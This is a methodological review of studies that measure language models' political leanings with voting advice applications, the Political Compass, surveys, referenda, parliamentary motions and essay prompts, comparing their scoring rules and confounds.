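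For a Wahl-O-Mat with 38 statements, this comes to about 14,000 short replies per model. The same steps work for the Political Compass, with coordinates in place of party scores. If the budget doesn't cover all the steps, the negated statements and the different askers should be cut last, because they revealed problems that paraphrases and repeated runs had missed.

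## What the two questionnaires have found about language models

In January 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023) reported in *The political ideology of conversational AI* how it answered both kinds of questionnaire. They gave it the 38 statements of the 2021 Wahl-O-Mat, the 30 statements of the StemWijzer for that year's Dutch election and the 62 propositions of the Political Compass. Only 130 of the 630 statements mentioned in their abstract are different, because they gave ChatGPT the Wahl-O-Mat statements and the Political Compass propositions six times each.

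The prompts instructed ChatGPT to answer only with the listed options, but it often added a justification, and its replies to the VAA statements averaged 81 words. On the German statements, it agreed most with the Greens (72.4%), followed by the Left party (67.1%), the Social Democrats (64.5%), the Free Democrats and the Christian Democrats (both 55.3%), and the AfD (38.2%). On the Dutch statements, the green party GroenLinks came first with 47%, ahead of the Socialist Party and the Labour Party with 40% each. The Political Compass put ChatGPT in the left-libertarian quarter all six times. The published map shows these positions as dots, without coordinates.

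The Dutch percentages are lower mainly because StemWijzer gives points only for identical answers, and ChatGPT was neutral on 11 of the 30 statements. Under the Wahl-O-Mat's rule, which gives half credit when only one side is neutral, the same answers would be a 63% match with GroenLinks.

The six rounds with the German statements show roughly how much the percentages vary. After the main round, Hartmann and colleagues repeated the prompts unchanged, reversed the order of the statements, added polite phrases, negated every statement and translated the prompts into Spanish. The Greens came first or tied for first every time, with 65.8% to 78.9%, and the AfD always came last, with 31.6% to 44.7%. But repeating the prompts unchanged lowered the Greens' score by 6.6 points and raised the AfD's by 6.5. None of the deliberate changes moved either score further than that, so the experiment can't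 separate their effects from ordinary variation between runs.

ChatGPT agreed with 20 of the German statements and rejected only five, so it may have had a habit of agreeing. Based on the parties' published answers, a respondent who agreed with every statement in this edition would score 63.2% with the Greens and 50% with the AfD, a gap of 13 points. ChatGPT's gap was 34 points. The negated statements are a better check, because a respondent who agreed with all of them would come out 13 points closer to the AfD, while ChatGPT came out 37 points closer to the Greens.

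The comparison with the election result is less convincing. Hartmann and colleagues divided each party's agreement score by the sum of all six scores and treated the result as the probability that ChatGPT would vote for that party. This gave the Left party 13.7 percentage points more than its share of the real vote. Most of that surplus comes from the method, because a respondent who agreed equally with all six parties would get a probability of 16.7% for each, which is more than 11 points above the Left party's share.

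### Later studies with voting advice applications

Rettenberger and colleagues tested five open models on the Wahl-O-Mat for the 2024 European election. Their prompt described the model as an honest bot that gives its opinion on political statements. To prevent long or evasive replies, they began the model's reply with the words "My opinion in one word" and had the model continue from there. The largest recent model, Llama 3 70B, never answered "neutral". In German, it agreed 88.2% with the Greens and 21.1% with the AfD. The much smaller Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B agreed no more than 75% with any party.

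Several of the same researchers examined the effect of size more closely in *Large Means Left*, which used the Wahl-O-Mat for the 2025 federal election and seven open models. They first gave each party in parliament a hypothetical number of seats in proportion to the model's agreement with it, and then calculated the average position of those seats:

$$\theta=\frac{\sum_i p_i n_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of seats for party $i$, and $p_i$ is its place in the seating order: −1 for the Left party, −0.5 for the Social Democrats, 0 for the Greens, 0.5 for the Christian Democrats and 1 for the AfD. On average, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were 9% left of the centre, those with 32 billion were 14% left and those with 70 billion 22%.

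These figures look small because the formula gives every party some seats, which pulls the average towards the middle. With GPT-4.1's scores on the 2021 edition, it gives only 25%, even though the model agreed with the Greens almost 62 points more than with the AfD. The formula also counts agreement with the Greens as centrist, since they sit in the middle of the chamber. The paper compares the models with the real parliament, whose seats average 37% to the right, but voters give their party vote to one party, while the formula spreads a model's agreement over all five.

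The trend for larger models to score further left is clear, but it rests on seven models and has at least two possible explanations. Larger models may hold more left-wing positions, or they may answer more consistently. Random answers pull a score towards the centre, and Ceron and colleagues found more of them in small models when they tested reliability, so a small model could look moderate because it answers partly at random.

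The effect of language differs between studies. In Rettenberger and colleagues' tests, most models were more neutral in English than in German. *Large Means Left* reports the opposite for most of its models. One of them, Simplescaling S1, gave 21 neutral answers in German and none in English. In *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Kurtulus and Kruspe put the 2025 statements to three commercial models 100 times in each language. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5)'s match with the Greens rose from 58% in English to 84% in German, and its match with the AfD rose from 11% to 26%. The most likely reason is that the model gave fewer neutral answers in German. Only identical answers counted as matches, and parties rarely choose "neutral", so a model that gives fewer neutral answers will match more of the answers of parties across the spectrum.

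How a study scores neutral answers can affect its results more than which model it tests. For *GermanPartiesQA*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) collected 418 Wahl-O-Mat statements from one federal and ten state elections and put each one to six commercial models ten times. They then scored the same answers with and without half credit for neutral answers.

| Model and rule | Left party | Greens | Social Democrats | Christian Democrats | FDP | AfD |
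|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, half credit | 71.7 | 75.8 | 71.4 | 49.8 | 49.7 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o, identical answers | 56.3 | 60.9 | 56.9 | 32.2 | 33.3 | 19.5 |
| Claude 2.1, half credit | 55.5 | 56.8 | 55.4 | 55.4 | 54.7 | 51.2 |
| Claude 2.1, identical answers | 9.3 | 13.6 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 4.2 |

Claude 2.1's scores without half credit show that it hardly took sides, although with half credit it looks like a centrist that agrees with every party a little more than half the time. The two scores differ by half the share of statements on which exactly one side is neutral. They differ by 47 points for Claude 2.1 and the AfD, so exactly one of the two was neutral on 94% of the statements, and it was almost certainly the model.

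A model that declines to give political opinions can still show a strong leaning when told to play a voter. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* tested GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models on the 2025 statements five times each, and gave some statements double weight. DeepSeek V3 replied that an AI could not give personal opinions until it was told to assume the role of a voter. It then agreed 86.3% with the Social Democrats, 84.8% with the Greens and 25.4% with the AfD. These figures describe the voter that DeepSeek V3 portrays when nobody specifies the voter's politics. GPT-4o was closest to the Left party (80.7%), just ahead of the Greens (79.6%), but its score with the Left party had a standard deviation of 11.8 points over the five runs, so the 1.1-point gap doesn't show which party it was closer to.

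In February and March 2026, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues gave statements from the Danish candidate tests of 2022 and 2026 to models from six families, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. They placed the answers on an economic and a libertarian–authoritarian axis, so, as in the Political Compass, someone had to decide which direction agreement with each statement counted towards. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers*, a news article about the study, all the models were at the centre or to the left of it, near the Social Democrats and the green party The Alternative.

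The Danish researchers also asked chatbots to recommend parties to invented voters whose opinions came from real candidates' answers. The chatbots recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance too often. Similarly, Gemini recommended the AfD too often in Atkinson and Saproza's German test. So a model's own answers predict poorly which party it will recommend.

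The next table lists one result from each of these studies.

| Study | Questionnaire | Model | What the score counts | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartmann and colleagues | Wahl-O-Mat 2021 | ChatGPT, early 2023 | Half credit if one side is neutral | Greens 72%, AfD 38% |
| Hartmann and colleagues | StemWijzer 2021 | ChatGPT, early 2023 | Identical answers | GroenLinks 47% |
| Rettenberger and colleagues | Wahl-O-Mat 2024 (European election) | Llama 3 70B, in German | Half credit | Greens 88%, AfD 21% |
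| Batzner and colleagues | Wahl-O-Mat, 11 elections | GPT-4o | Half credit | Greens 76%, AfD 35% |
| *A Cautionary Tale* | Wahl-O-Mat 2025 | GPT-4o | Half credit, some statements doubled | Left party 81%, AfD 27% |
| Kurtulus and Kruspe | Wahl-O-Mat 2025 | GPT-3.5, in German | Identical answers, refusals count as mismatches | Greens 84%, AfD 26% |
| *Large Means Left* | Wahl-O-Mat 2025 | Models with 70 billion parameters | Average position of hypothetical seats | 22% left of centre |
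| Graham and colleagues | Wahl-O-Mat 2021 | GPT-4.1 | Half credit, weighted by answer probabilities | Greens 86%, AfD 24% |
| University of Copenhagen | Danish candidate test 2022 | Models from six families | Position on two axes | Centre or left of centre |

These percentages are not a reliable way to rank the models, because the statements, the party answers and the prompts differed, and any of these could have caused the gap between GPT-3.5's 84% and GPT-4o's 76%. The scoring differed too. GPT-3.5's figure counts only identical answers, while GPT-4o's includes half credit, so the gap would be larger if both were scored the same way.

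The rows for GPT-4.1 and the ChatGPT of early 2023 use the same edition and nearly the same rule. GPT-4.1's agreement with the Greens is almost 62 points higher than with the AfD, against 34 points for ChatGPT. Most of this apparent move to the left may reflect fewer neutral answers. ChatGPT was neutral on 13 of the 38 statements, and on the other 25 it agreed 82% with the Greens and 30% with the AfD, a gap of 52 points.

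The order of the parties is more consistent than the percentages. In all the German rows that give party scores, a party left of the centre comes first and the AfD is far behind. This is decent evidence about the models tested, most of which date from 2023 to 2025, although the studies share a tool, many party answers and some of the models.

### The same models on both questionnaires

The best way to compare the two questionnaires is to give both to the same models, preferably models that differ in a known way. Graham and colleagues gave both to GPT-4.1 and seven versions of it that they had trained further. They trained five versions on answers to 200 economics questions, written from a left-leaning, right-leaning or balanced point of view. The left-leaning and right-leaning answers came in two styles, academic prose and conversational chatbot prose. The researchers trained the other two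 versions on 100 answers about musical taste. The right-coded answers expressed a preference for country music, and the left-coded ones for pop, indie and hip-hop. Neither set mentioned parties, politicians or policies.

The first two columns of numbers are Political Compass coordinates, where negative means left or libertarian. The others are percentages of agreement on the 2021 Wahl-O-Mat.

| Further training | Economic | Social | Left party | Greens | Social Democrats | Christian Democrats | FDP | AfD |
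|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −8.38 | −8.10 | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.7 | 37.1 | 48.9 | 24.2 |
| Left economics, academic | −10.00 | −9.49 | 92.7 | 90.1 | 70.5 | 27.1 | 40.2 | 17.9 |
| Left economics, chatbot tone | −8.75 | −8.15 | 93.2 | 90.5 | 70.0 | 26.6 | 39.7 | 17.4 |
| Left-coded music | −9.63 | −8.82 | 92.1 | 89.5 | 71.1 | 27.6 | 40.8 | 18.4 |
| Balanced economics | −3.50 | −5.74 | 68.9 | 77.8 | 66.4 | 47.6 | 54.9 | 34.1 |
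| Right economics, academic | −4.00 | −6.62 | 65.9 | 74.6 | 68.5 | 48.0 | 63.2 | 33.7 |
| Right economics, chatbot tone | +1.38 | −5.95 | 44.4 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 62.0 | 76.6 | 49.7 |
| Right-coded music | +3.38 | +6.10 | 10.0 | 17.8 | 33.5 | 74.2 | 65.2 | 88.8 |

Across the eight models, the Greens' lead over the AfD shrank as the economic coordinate on the Political Compass moved right, with a correlation of −0.92. The compass quadrants also matched the closest parties. The version with right-leaning economics in a chatbot's tone landed in the right-libertarian quadrant and was closest to the FDP, which favours free markets and individual liberties. The version with country music landed in the right-authoritarian quadrant and was closest to the AfD.

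This high correlation is weaker evidence that the two questionnaires agree than it seems, because all eight models come from GPT-4.1 and the researchers chose most of the training material to push them in opposite directions. Models that haven't been trained to differ lie closer together, and the two questionnaires would probably agree less about their order.

The table contains disagreements of this kind. The two versions with left-leaning economics got practically identical results on the Wahl-O-Mat, within half a point for every party, but were more than a point apart on both axes of the Political Compass. The version with the chatbot's tone scored almost the same as the original GPT-4.1 on the Political Compass, but its agreement with the Left party on the Wahl-O-Mat was more than 10 points higher.

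The scoring may explain this. Graham and colleagues submitted only the most likely answers to the Political Compass, whereas the Wahl-O-Mat scores are weighted by probability. If the probability of "agree" rises from 55% to 95%, the Wahl-O-Mat scores change but the Political Compass coordinates stay the same. The Political Compass also distinguishes "agree" from "strongly agree", which the Wahl-O-Mat does not. The academic version reached −10.00, the left end of the economic axis, so the coordinates could not show any further move to the left.

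Balanced economics answers moved the economic coordinate 4.9 points to the right, slightly more than right-leaning answers in the same academic style did (4.4 points). Someone who tested only the right-leaning version would have attributed the whole shift to its political slant. Graham and colleagues suggest that even balanced economics is to the right of what GPT-4.1 says by default. The Wahl-O-Mat also shows a shift for the balanced version, but it places the right-leaning version 8 points closer to the FDP than the balanced one, as expected on economics.

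### The Political Compass and the World Values Survey

For their comparison with the World Values Survey, Faulborn and colleagues gave 11 models 30 versions of each statement, made by combining three wordings with ten openings. They collected three replies to each version. Nine of the ten openings let the model answer in free text, and a trained classifier then labelled the replies as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated.

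For the left-wing statements and the right-wing statements separately, they subtracted the share of replies that disagreed from the share that agreed. The final score is

$$\text{Bias}=\frac{B_{\text{right}}-B_{\text{left}}}{2}$$

where $B_{\text{right}}$ and $B_{\text{left}}$ are the two differences. It runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that agrees with everything scores 1 on both parts and therefore 0 overall, so a habit of agreeing does not look like a leaning.

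The Political Compass propositions exaggerated GPT-3.5's overall leaning and the cultural leaning of a Llama 2 model and both Mistral models. For GPT-4 and the larger Falcon model, the choice of questionnaire made little or no difference. The two questionnaires' rankings of the models had a Kendall's tau of 0.71 on economic questions and 0.60 on cultural ones. Ignoring ties, this means that the questionnaires ordered about 47 of the 55 pairs of models the same way on economics, and about 44 on culture.

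Calling the Political Compass result exaggerated means assuming that the survey's figure is more accurate, and there is no third measurement to settle that. The survey's documentation is a good reason to prefer it. Another is that the Political Compass includes propositions that almost any well-behaved chatbot will reject, such as the one about racial superiority. Rejecting it moves the score away from the right, even though moderate conservatives would reject it too, and a few such propositions are enough to push a score further from the centre.

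Single items can also suggest the opposite leaning. GPT-3.5 agreed with the Political Compass statement that people who refuse work should not expect society's support, a right-wing answer. It also agreed with the survey statement that the government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone, a left-wing answer. Someone could hold both views, but if a questionnaire included only one of the statements, the model's position on welfare would look very different depending on which one it was.

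Faulborn and colleagues did not include any VAA statements, so their result doesn't show that VAAs exaggerate less. They also discarded about a third of the replies because the classifier labelled them with low confidence. If those were mostly hedged replies, the remaining ones would overstate how often the models take a clear position.

### What agreement between instruments shows

Different questionnaires mostly put the same models on the same side, so the leftward results are unlikely to come from a quirk in the Political Compass's scoring key or from one German editor's choice of statements. The agreement is weaker evidence that the leaning also appears outside questionnaires, because a distortion shared by all the questionnaires would make their results agree too.

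The two questionnaires have much in common. Both consist of short political sentences followed by a list of options, and both may suggest to the model that a pollster is asking, which Törnberg and Schimmel found to matter. Graham and colleagues collected the answers to both in the same way.

The question format changed which of the researchers' trained models appeared further to the right. The researchers first asked the models open questions on subjects such as criminal justice and education, and had another model rate the replies on a scale from 0 to 1. The version with right-leaning academic economics scored 0.20 to the right of GPT-4.1, and the version with the chatbot's tone scored 0.13 to the right. The researchers then turned the same questions into choices between a left-coded and a right-coded answer. GPT-4.1 picked the left-coded answer 70% of the time, the academic version 42%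 and the chatbot-tone version 33%.

The Political Compass and the Wahl-O-Mat both place the chatbot-tone version further right, as the multiple-choice result does. This agreement may reflect a shared error, though it would look like confirmation if there were no other evidence. All the methods show that both versions moved to the right. This suggests that questionnaires are more reliable for finding the direction of a large change than for finding which of two changes was larger.

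Evidence from other formats is therefore more informative than another multiple-choice test. In Faulborn and colleagues' study, where most answers were free text, the models trained to follow instructions still generally leaned left, although GPT-4 was close to the centre. The study counted neutral replies in the total, which pulls a score towards zero, so GPT-4 may have been moderate or avoided taking sides.

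### What the nearest party and the single statements add

A VAA result names a party, which is easier to understand than a coordinate. Few people could say what an economic score of +1.38 implies, but many Germans know roughly what it means to be closest to the FDP. The party also puts the result in the context of national politics. Hartmann and colleagues used VAA answers to map ChatGPT alongside the parties and found it fairly close to the German liberals but further from the Dutch ones. They attribute the difference to the stronger influence of liberalism in Dutch politics.

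ChatGPT gave the opposite answer to the Greens, its nearest party, on four of the 38 statements. It opposed a general speed limit on motorways and supported abolishing the solidarity surcharge (a supplementary tax), granting asylum only to people who face political persecution, and letting companies decide whether their employees may work from home. The AfD gave the same answer as ChatGPT on all four. On the Dutch statements, ChatGPT opposed free childcare three days a week and supported replacing prison with community service less often. The second answer fits the support for law and order that Ceron and colleagues found in several left-leaning models.

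*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of the Swedish election, argues for looking at issues separately, because a model that is fairly neutral on average on a left–right scale can still use pro-environmental language about climate and tough-on-crime language about gang violence.

Single answers are much less reliable than averages, as ChatGPT's answers on cannabis show. On the Political Compass, it agreed that possession for personal use should not be a crime. It was neutral on the Wahl-O-Mat's proposal for controlled sales, and it rejected StemWijzer's proposal to legalise both the purchase and the sale of soft drugs by coffee shops. These answers don't strictly contradict each other, but each one alone would give a different impression of ChatGPT's position on drug policy.

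Translation adds to the uncertainty. Hartmann and colleagues used translation software, and in their published English list the statement that Germany should leave the European Union reads "Germany is said to leave". If ChatGPT received that sentence, its answer may have been about a rumour instead of a policy. A few such errors hardly affect a score based on 38 statements, but they can invalidate a claim about the answer to a single statement.

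### Why the results lean left

Researchers have proposed several causes for the models' lean, and more than one may be right. The most common suggestion is the training text. Stephan Raaijmakers, a professor at Leiden, told Universiteit Leiden (2023) that language models reflect the biases of the texts in their database, and *Large Means Left* also considers this a reasonable guess. This would explain why models from different companies and countries lean the same way. The Chinese model DeepSeek V3, for example, agreed with German parties in much the same pattern as GPT-4o.

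Raaijmakers also mentioned the later stage of training, in which people write or rate example answers. Faulborn and colleagues provide some evidence for this explanation. In all three families of open models they tested, the base models, which have learned only to continue text, scored near zero, while the versions trained to follow instructions were clearly further left. However, the base models' answers were poor and very variable, so their scores near zero may partly reflect noise. The experiment with musical taste also supports this explanation, since 100 answers were enough to move GPT-4.1 almost 12 points on the economic axis. Developers could shift a model's politics with training examples that they do not consider political.

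Safety measures are another possible cause. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's content filters may have contributed. A company that trains its model not to demean minorities will probably also make it reject some right-wing propositions about race and sex, without intending to favour a party. This explanation is less plausible for answers to statements about rent or the minimum wage.

These studies give less support to the idea that developers deliberately design their models' political leanings. xAI's leadership said it wanted its model Grok to be less "woke", but in Kurtulus and Kruspe's test, Grok 3 mini matched the Greens best in English (66%) and the AfD worst (11%). This result comes from only one small model and doesn't rule out deliberate choices elsewhere.

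The leaning may also be a default that a prompt can easily change. In Batzner and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's agreement with the Christian Democrats rose by more than 24 points when the prompt introduced the user as the party's leader in parliament. Claude 3 Sonnet's rose by about 2. Telling the model to play the politician had nearly the same effect. In *Moral Priming*, Kwakernaak (2026) had four recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, fill in the 2025 StemWijzer for invented voters. The prompts described the voters' moral values but never mentioned a party. The answers spread across several groups of parties, so these models can evidently answer like voters who are not on the left.

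Finally, part of the leftward result may come from comparing models with election results. Researchers often compare a model's closest party with that party's share of the vote, as Hartmann and colleagues did with the Greens' 14.8%. But people who answer policy statements do not match parties in proportion to the vote. In the Belgian simulation by Walgrave and colleagues, the Socialists' share of matches was more than twice their share of the vote. If German voters behave similarly, some of them would match the Greens or the Left party without voting for them. Comparing models with the scores of real users on the same edition would be fairer, and could make the models look less unusual than the election results do.

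## Whether questionnaire answers predict responses to real proposals and open questions

A voting advice application may depend less on its designer than the Political Compass does and still not show how a model responds outside a questionnaire. GPT-4.1 agreed 86% with the Greens on the Wahl-O-Mat, but it might summarize a Green tax bill fairly, or vote against the bill if asked. Researchers have tested whether questionnaire scores predict such responses by having models vote on real proposals and by grading their replies to open requests.

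### Smartvote and 48 Swiss referenda

Swiss parties recommend a yes or no vote before national referenda, so researchers can compare a model's votes with the parties' positions, much as they do with its questionnaire answers. Citizens receive an official booklet that summarises each proposal, explains the background, gives arguments for and against, and states the government's recommendation.

In June 2026, Barmettler combined the Smartvote comparison of 66 models and 184 members of parliament with a second experiment, in which nine leading models voted yes or no on 48 federal proposals from March 2021 to March 2026. The models received text from the official booklet in German, French, Italian or Romansh. Some prompts contained only the summary, some added the background, and some contained the full text, including the arguments. The main analysis uses the German summaries and covers eight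 models, because Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98% of those summaries.

On Smartvote, the correlation between the parties' left–right order and a model's agreement with them averaged −0.77 for the eight models, so agreement mostly fell from left to right. On the referenda it averaged +0.34, and none of the eight correlations was significant on its own. Agreement on the referenda was generally highest in the middle, with Die Mitte and the liberal FDP. A correlation describes such a pattern badly, so the positive average doesn't mean that the models leaned right. The models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more than with Die Mitte on Smartvote, but 22 points less on the referenda. Claude was an exception, because it agreed most with the Green Liberals on both.

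All eight correlations moved in the same direction, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The evidence is much weaker for Barmettler's other claim, that a model's position on the Smartvote map does not predict whether it sides with the left or the right in referenda. The correlation was −0.25, but with eight models it would have to be about 0.74 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance. The models also lay close together on the map, which left little difference between them to predict anything from.

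### Models that vote no, and models that change with the language

The eight models differed in how they became centrists. The table shows how often each model accepted the proposals when it saw only the summary, and how many proposals received the same vote from it in every language it answered in.

| Model | Yes votes in German | Lowest and highest share of yes votes in the four languages | Same vote in every language |
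|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 46–48% | 97.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46–50% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 45–52% | 83.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 6–17% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 54–60% | 81.2% |
| Command A | 50% | 40–54% | 77.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 54–94% | 58.3% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 17–82% | 50.0% |

Grok accepted only three of the 48 proposals and Mistral only eight. Barmettler classified 23 proposals as progressive and 17 as conservative. Grok rejected 91% of the progressive ones and 94% of the conservative ones, and Mistral rejected 78% and 88%. Barmettler calls this an aversion to change. A habit of answering "no" could explain the results equally well, because a yes vote in these referenda nearly always means a change. Asking the models whether the law should stay as it is would separate the two explanations.

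Grok and Qwen were equally consistent across languages, but Grok's result is less impressive because a model that rejects almost everything will often give the same answer in all four languages by chance. If each model's answers in different languages were unrelated, their shares of yes votes would still produce four matching answers on about 61% of proposals for Grok and about 12% for Qwen.

Mistral's 82% in Romansh is based on only about 28 answers, because it refused to vote on 42% of the proposals in that language. Llama's figures of 65% in German and 94% in Italian do not have this problem. The differences between a model's German and French answers did not match those between German-speaking and French-speaking cantons, so the models were probably not imitating local opinion. For Mistral and Llama, a single score from a German questionnaire does little to predict what an Italian-speaking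 user would get.

### Does the lean disappear on a real ballot?

Barmettler concludes that the left lean disappears when the models are given concrete ballot proposals, and compares the models to cautious civil servants. These models did shift on these votes, but several things besides concreteness could have caused it.

Smartvote offers four possible answers and the referenda offer two. Barmettler argues that a shorter scale lowers agreement overall but can't shift it from left to right, and concedes that the study can't fully separate the effect of the scale from a change in behaviour. The scale is unlikely to explain the shift. Smartvote agreement in this study uses squared differences, which favour parties with mild or divided answers, so moving to yes and no should have lowered agreement with the centre parties. Reducing the models' Smartvote answers to yes and no and scoring them again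 would still be worthwhile.

The referenda also concern different policies from the Smartvote questions, which Barmettler does not list as a limitation. A model that gives left-wing answers on welfare and right-wing answers on crime could match the Social Democrats on one set of topics and Die Mitte on another, even if its position on each policy stayed the same. Many Swiss referenda also challenge a law that parliament has passed, or put forward an initiative that parliament opposes. Centre parties usually belong to the parliamentary majority, so a respondent who tends to side with the majority will look centrist. A fairer test would pair each referendum with a questionnaire statement on the same policy.

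The models may also have known the results. GPT-5.4 voted with the Swiss majority on 47 of the 48 proposals. Barmettler calls memory the most serious problem for this finding, but argues that it can't explain the shift to the centre, because knowing the outcome does not determine which party's recommendation a model matches. For GPT-5.4, however, the outcomes nearly determine how often it agreed with each party, since that number can differ by at most one from the number of times the party was on the winning side. If Die Mitte won more often than the Social Democrats, a model that merely remembered the results would look closer to Die Mitte.

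Barmettler checked whether the models were recalling vote results by comparing how often they matched the outcomes of votes held before and after their release. Command A matched 80% of the earlier outcomes and 75% of the later ones, and Llama matched 75% and 62.5%. These differences are not significant, but each model had only eight later votes, so a single vote changes the match rate by 12.5 points. New referenda will allow a better test, as long as researchers run it before the models' training data include the results.

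The official texts are another possible cause. The government publishes the booklets, and even a sober summary has to choose which consequences to mention. DeepSeek's votes matched the government's recommendation 89.1% of the time and Die Mitte's 88.4%. Barmettler interprets this as centrism rather than deference to authority, but the two rates are too close to tell which it is. Barmettler doesn't discuss a slant in the texts among the limitations either. Researchers could test for one by giving the models summaries written by each proposal's supporters and opponents.

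Barmettler's preferred explanation is that Smartvote asks about principles, while referenda ask about specific bills with costs. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that becomes more cautious when it sees the costs moves away from them. This fits Grok and Mistral, but the other six models accepted 45–65% of the proposals. The contrast between principles and bills is also weaker than it sounds. One Smartvote question proposes a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, and the Smartvote prompts included arguments from both sides, while the referendum summaries did not. If details and costs caused the shift, the longer texts should have changed many votes. But the models' votes were 81–96% consistent across the three text lengths, although Grok's share of yes votes rose from 6% to 25% with the full text.

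### Motions from three parliaments

In January 2026, *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* reported a different result for real proposals. The researchers collected motions and each party's votes on them. In a motion, members of parliament ask the government to act or state a view. The researchers kept only this request, because the preamble often contains persuasive language. The models then had to vote for or against each motion, though they could also abstain on the Spanish ones.

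| Parliament | Motions | Parties | Models agreed most with | Models agreed least with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2022–2024 | 2,701 | 15 | Left-wing parties, such as the Socialist Party and GreenLeft–Labour | The far-right PVV and Forum for Democracy |
| Norway, 2018–2024 | 10,584 | 9 | Red, the Socialist Left and the Greens | The Conservatives and the Progress Party |
| Spain, 2016–2025 | 2,480 | 10 | Left-wing parties | The conservative PP and the far-right Vox |

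The researchers also placed the models on two axes from the Chapel Hill survey. They used the parties' votes and expert ratings to fit a formula that predicts ratings from votes, then applied it to the models' votes. The models look more moderate on these axes. In the Netherlands they scored about 4 to 6 on the economic axis and 5 to 6 on the cultural one, where the progressive parties score 1 to 2. Noise may explain part of this, because it also tends to pull these positions towards the middle. Apart from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, the general models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and several of them voted with low confidence.

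In a further experiment, the researchers told the models which party had proposed each motion and left the text unchanged. The effect is the resulting change in support, so a model that supports 60% of motions without a party name and 50% when Vox is named as the proposer has an effect of −10 points. Most models became less supportive when the named party was on the right, and the drop was large for GPT-4o mini in all three countries. A general habit of saying yes or no can't explain this, because the researchers compared each model's votes with its own votes on the same motions without a party name.

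The researchers criticise voting advice applications and the Political Compass for relying on 20 to 65 statements that experts selected. To avoid such a selection, they included every motion from a given period in the Netherlands and Norway. The larger number helps, because if the items were independent, the margin of error with 2,701 motions would be about eight times smaller than with 38 statements. Using every motion also removes the researchers' choice of topics, but politicians still choose which motions to propose. An opposition party may propose one mainly to embarrass the government, and it may propose much the same thing several times.

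The Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish results are strong evidence that a left lean can persist when a model responds to real proposals. But they don't refute the Swiss result, because the parliamentary study used older and mostly much smaller models, and motions often propose something desirable with no mention of what it will cost.

How often the models say yes could also explain why the two studies differ. A model that supports most motions will resemble the parties that do the same, and one that rejects most referendum proposals will resemble the parties that recommend change less. If left-wing parties want change more often, the same political views could look left-wing in one study and centrist in the other. Reporting the scores of a respondent that always says yes and one that always says no would show how much this matters. A better test would be to give the same current models a VAA, a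 set of motions and a set of referenda from one country.

### Essays, poems and other writing tasks

People are more likely to ask a chatbot for an essay than for a vote, and earlier experiments with the Political Compass had shown that models can take different positions in free text than in their questionnaire answers. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026), in *IssueBench*, built a much larger test from prompts that users had sent to chatbots. They extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about". Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative version, which makes about 2.49 million possible prompts. The researchers used 1,000 of the templates to test ten models.

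Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, graded each text on a five-point scale from entirely in favour to entirely against. A model had a default stance on an issue if at least half of its texts from neutral prompts received the same grade. GPT-4o mini had a default stance on 180 of the 212 issues, which was neutral on 69 and positive or negative on 111.

Those 111 issues include domestic violence and the Holocaust, on which few people would want a balanced essay. But GPT-4o mini also wrote almost entirely favourable texts about gender-inclusive language and reducing carbon emissions, which are contested in American politics. The ten models took very similar stances. Two of the clearest exceptions were on China's internet restrictions and its political system, which the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek criticised less than the others did.

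To compare the models' stances with those of parties, Röttger and colleagues used answers from self-declared Democrats and Republicans on the website iSideWith. On a scale from −1 to 1, the models' stances were on average 0.27 from the Democrats' and 0.77 from the Republicans', and they were closer to the Democrats' on 17 of 20 issues. This supports the questionnaire results, using a task that people really give to models. However, only 20 of the 212 issues matched questions on the website, and its users are volunteers. A VAA would supply official party positions for every statement, so researchers could use its statements as essay subjects.

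The test also measured how well the models follow instructions to take a side. GPT-4o mini usually wrote in favour when told something was good (167 issues) and against when told it was bad (197 issues). The stronger its default stance, the harder it was to make it argue the opposite. A questionnaire can't measure this, although it matters to anyone who wants help writing a speech.

### When the prompt already takes a side

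When researchers write the prompts, the results depend partly on their choices, a problem that VAAs reduce. In August 2026, Chalkidis tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, using two sets of prompts. One set inserted a fixed phrase for each topic into templates. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the other set in full, using real prompts as examples. Both sets covered six topics and asked for information, an opinion or help with writing. Three models from different developers graded the replies on a scale from −2 to +2.

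The table shows average grades for prompts meant to be neutral. Negative numbers mean the replies stressed the urgency of climate change, and positive numbers mean they favoured Ukraine.

| Topic and request | Templates | Complete prompts written by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change, information | −1.63 | −0.39 |
| Climate change, opinion | −1.03 | −0.30 |
| Climate change, writing | −1.56 | −0.06 |
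| Russia and Ukraine, information | +0.79 | +0.06 |
| Russia and Ukraine, opinion | +1.16 | +0.26 |
| Russia and Ukraine, writing | +1.36 | +0.02 |

Chalkidis attributes the difference to the fixed phrases. One was "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which suggests that climate change calls for a response. Another mentioned the Russian invasion, which apparently led the model to treat the war as unjustified. Across all 18 combinations of topic and request, replies to the neutral templates averaged 0.48 points from the centre, compared with 0.07 for replies to the complete prompts.

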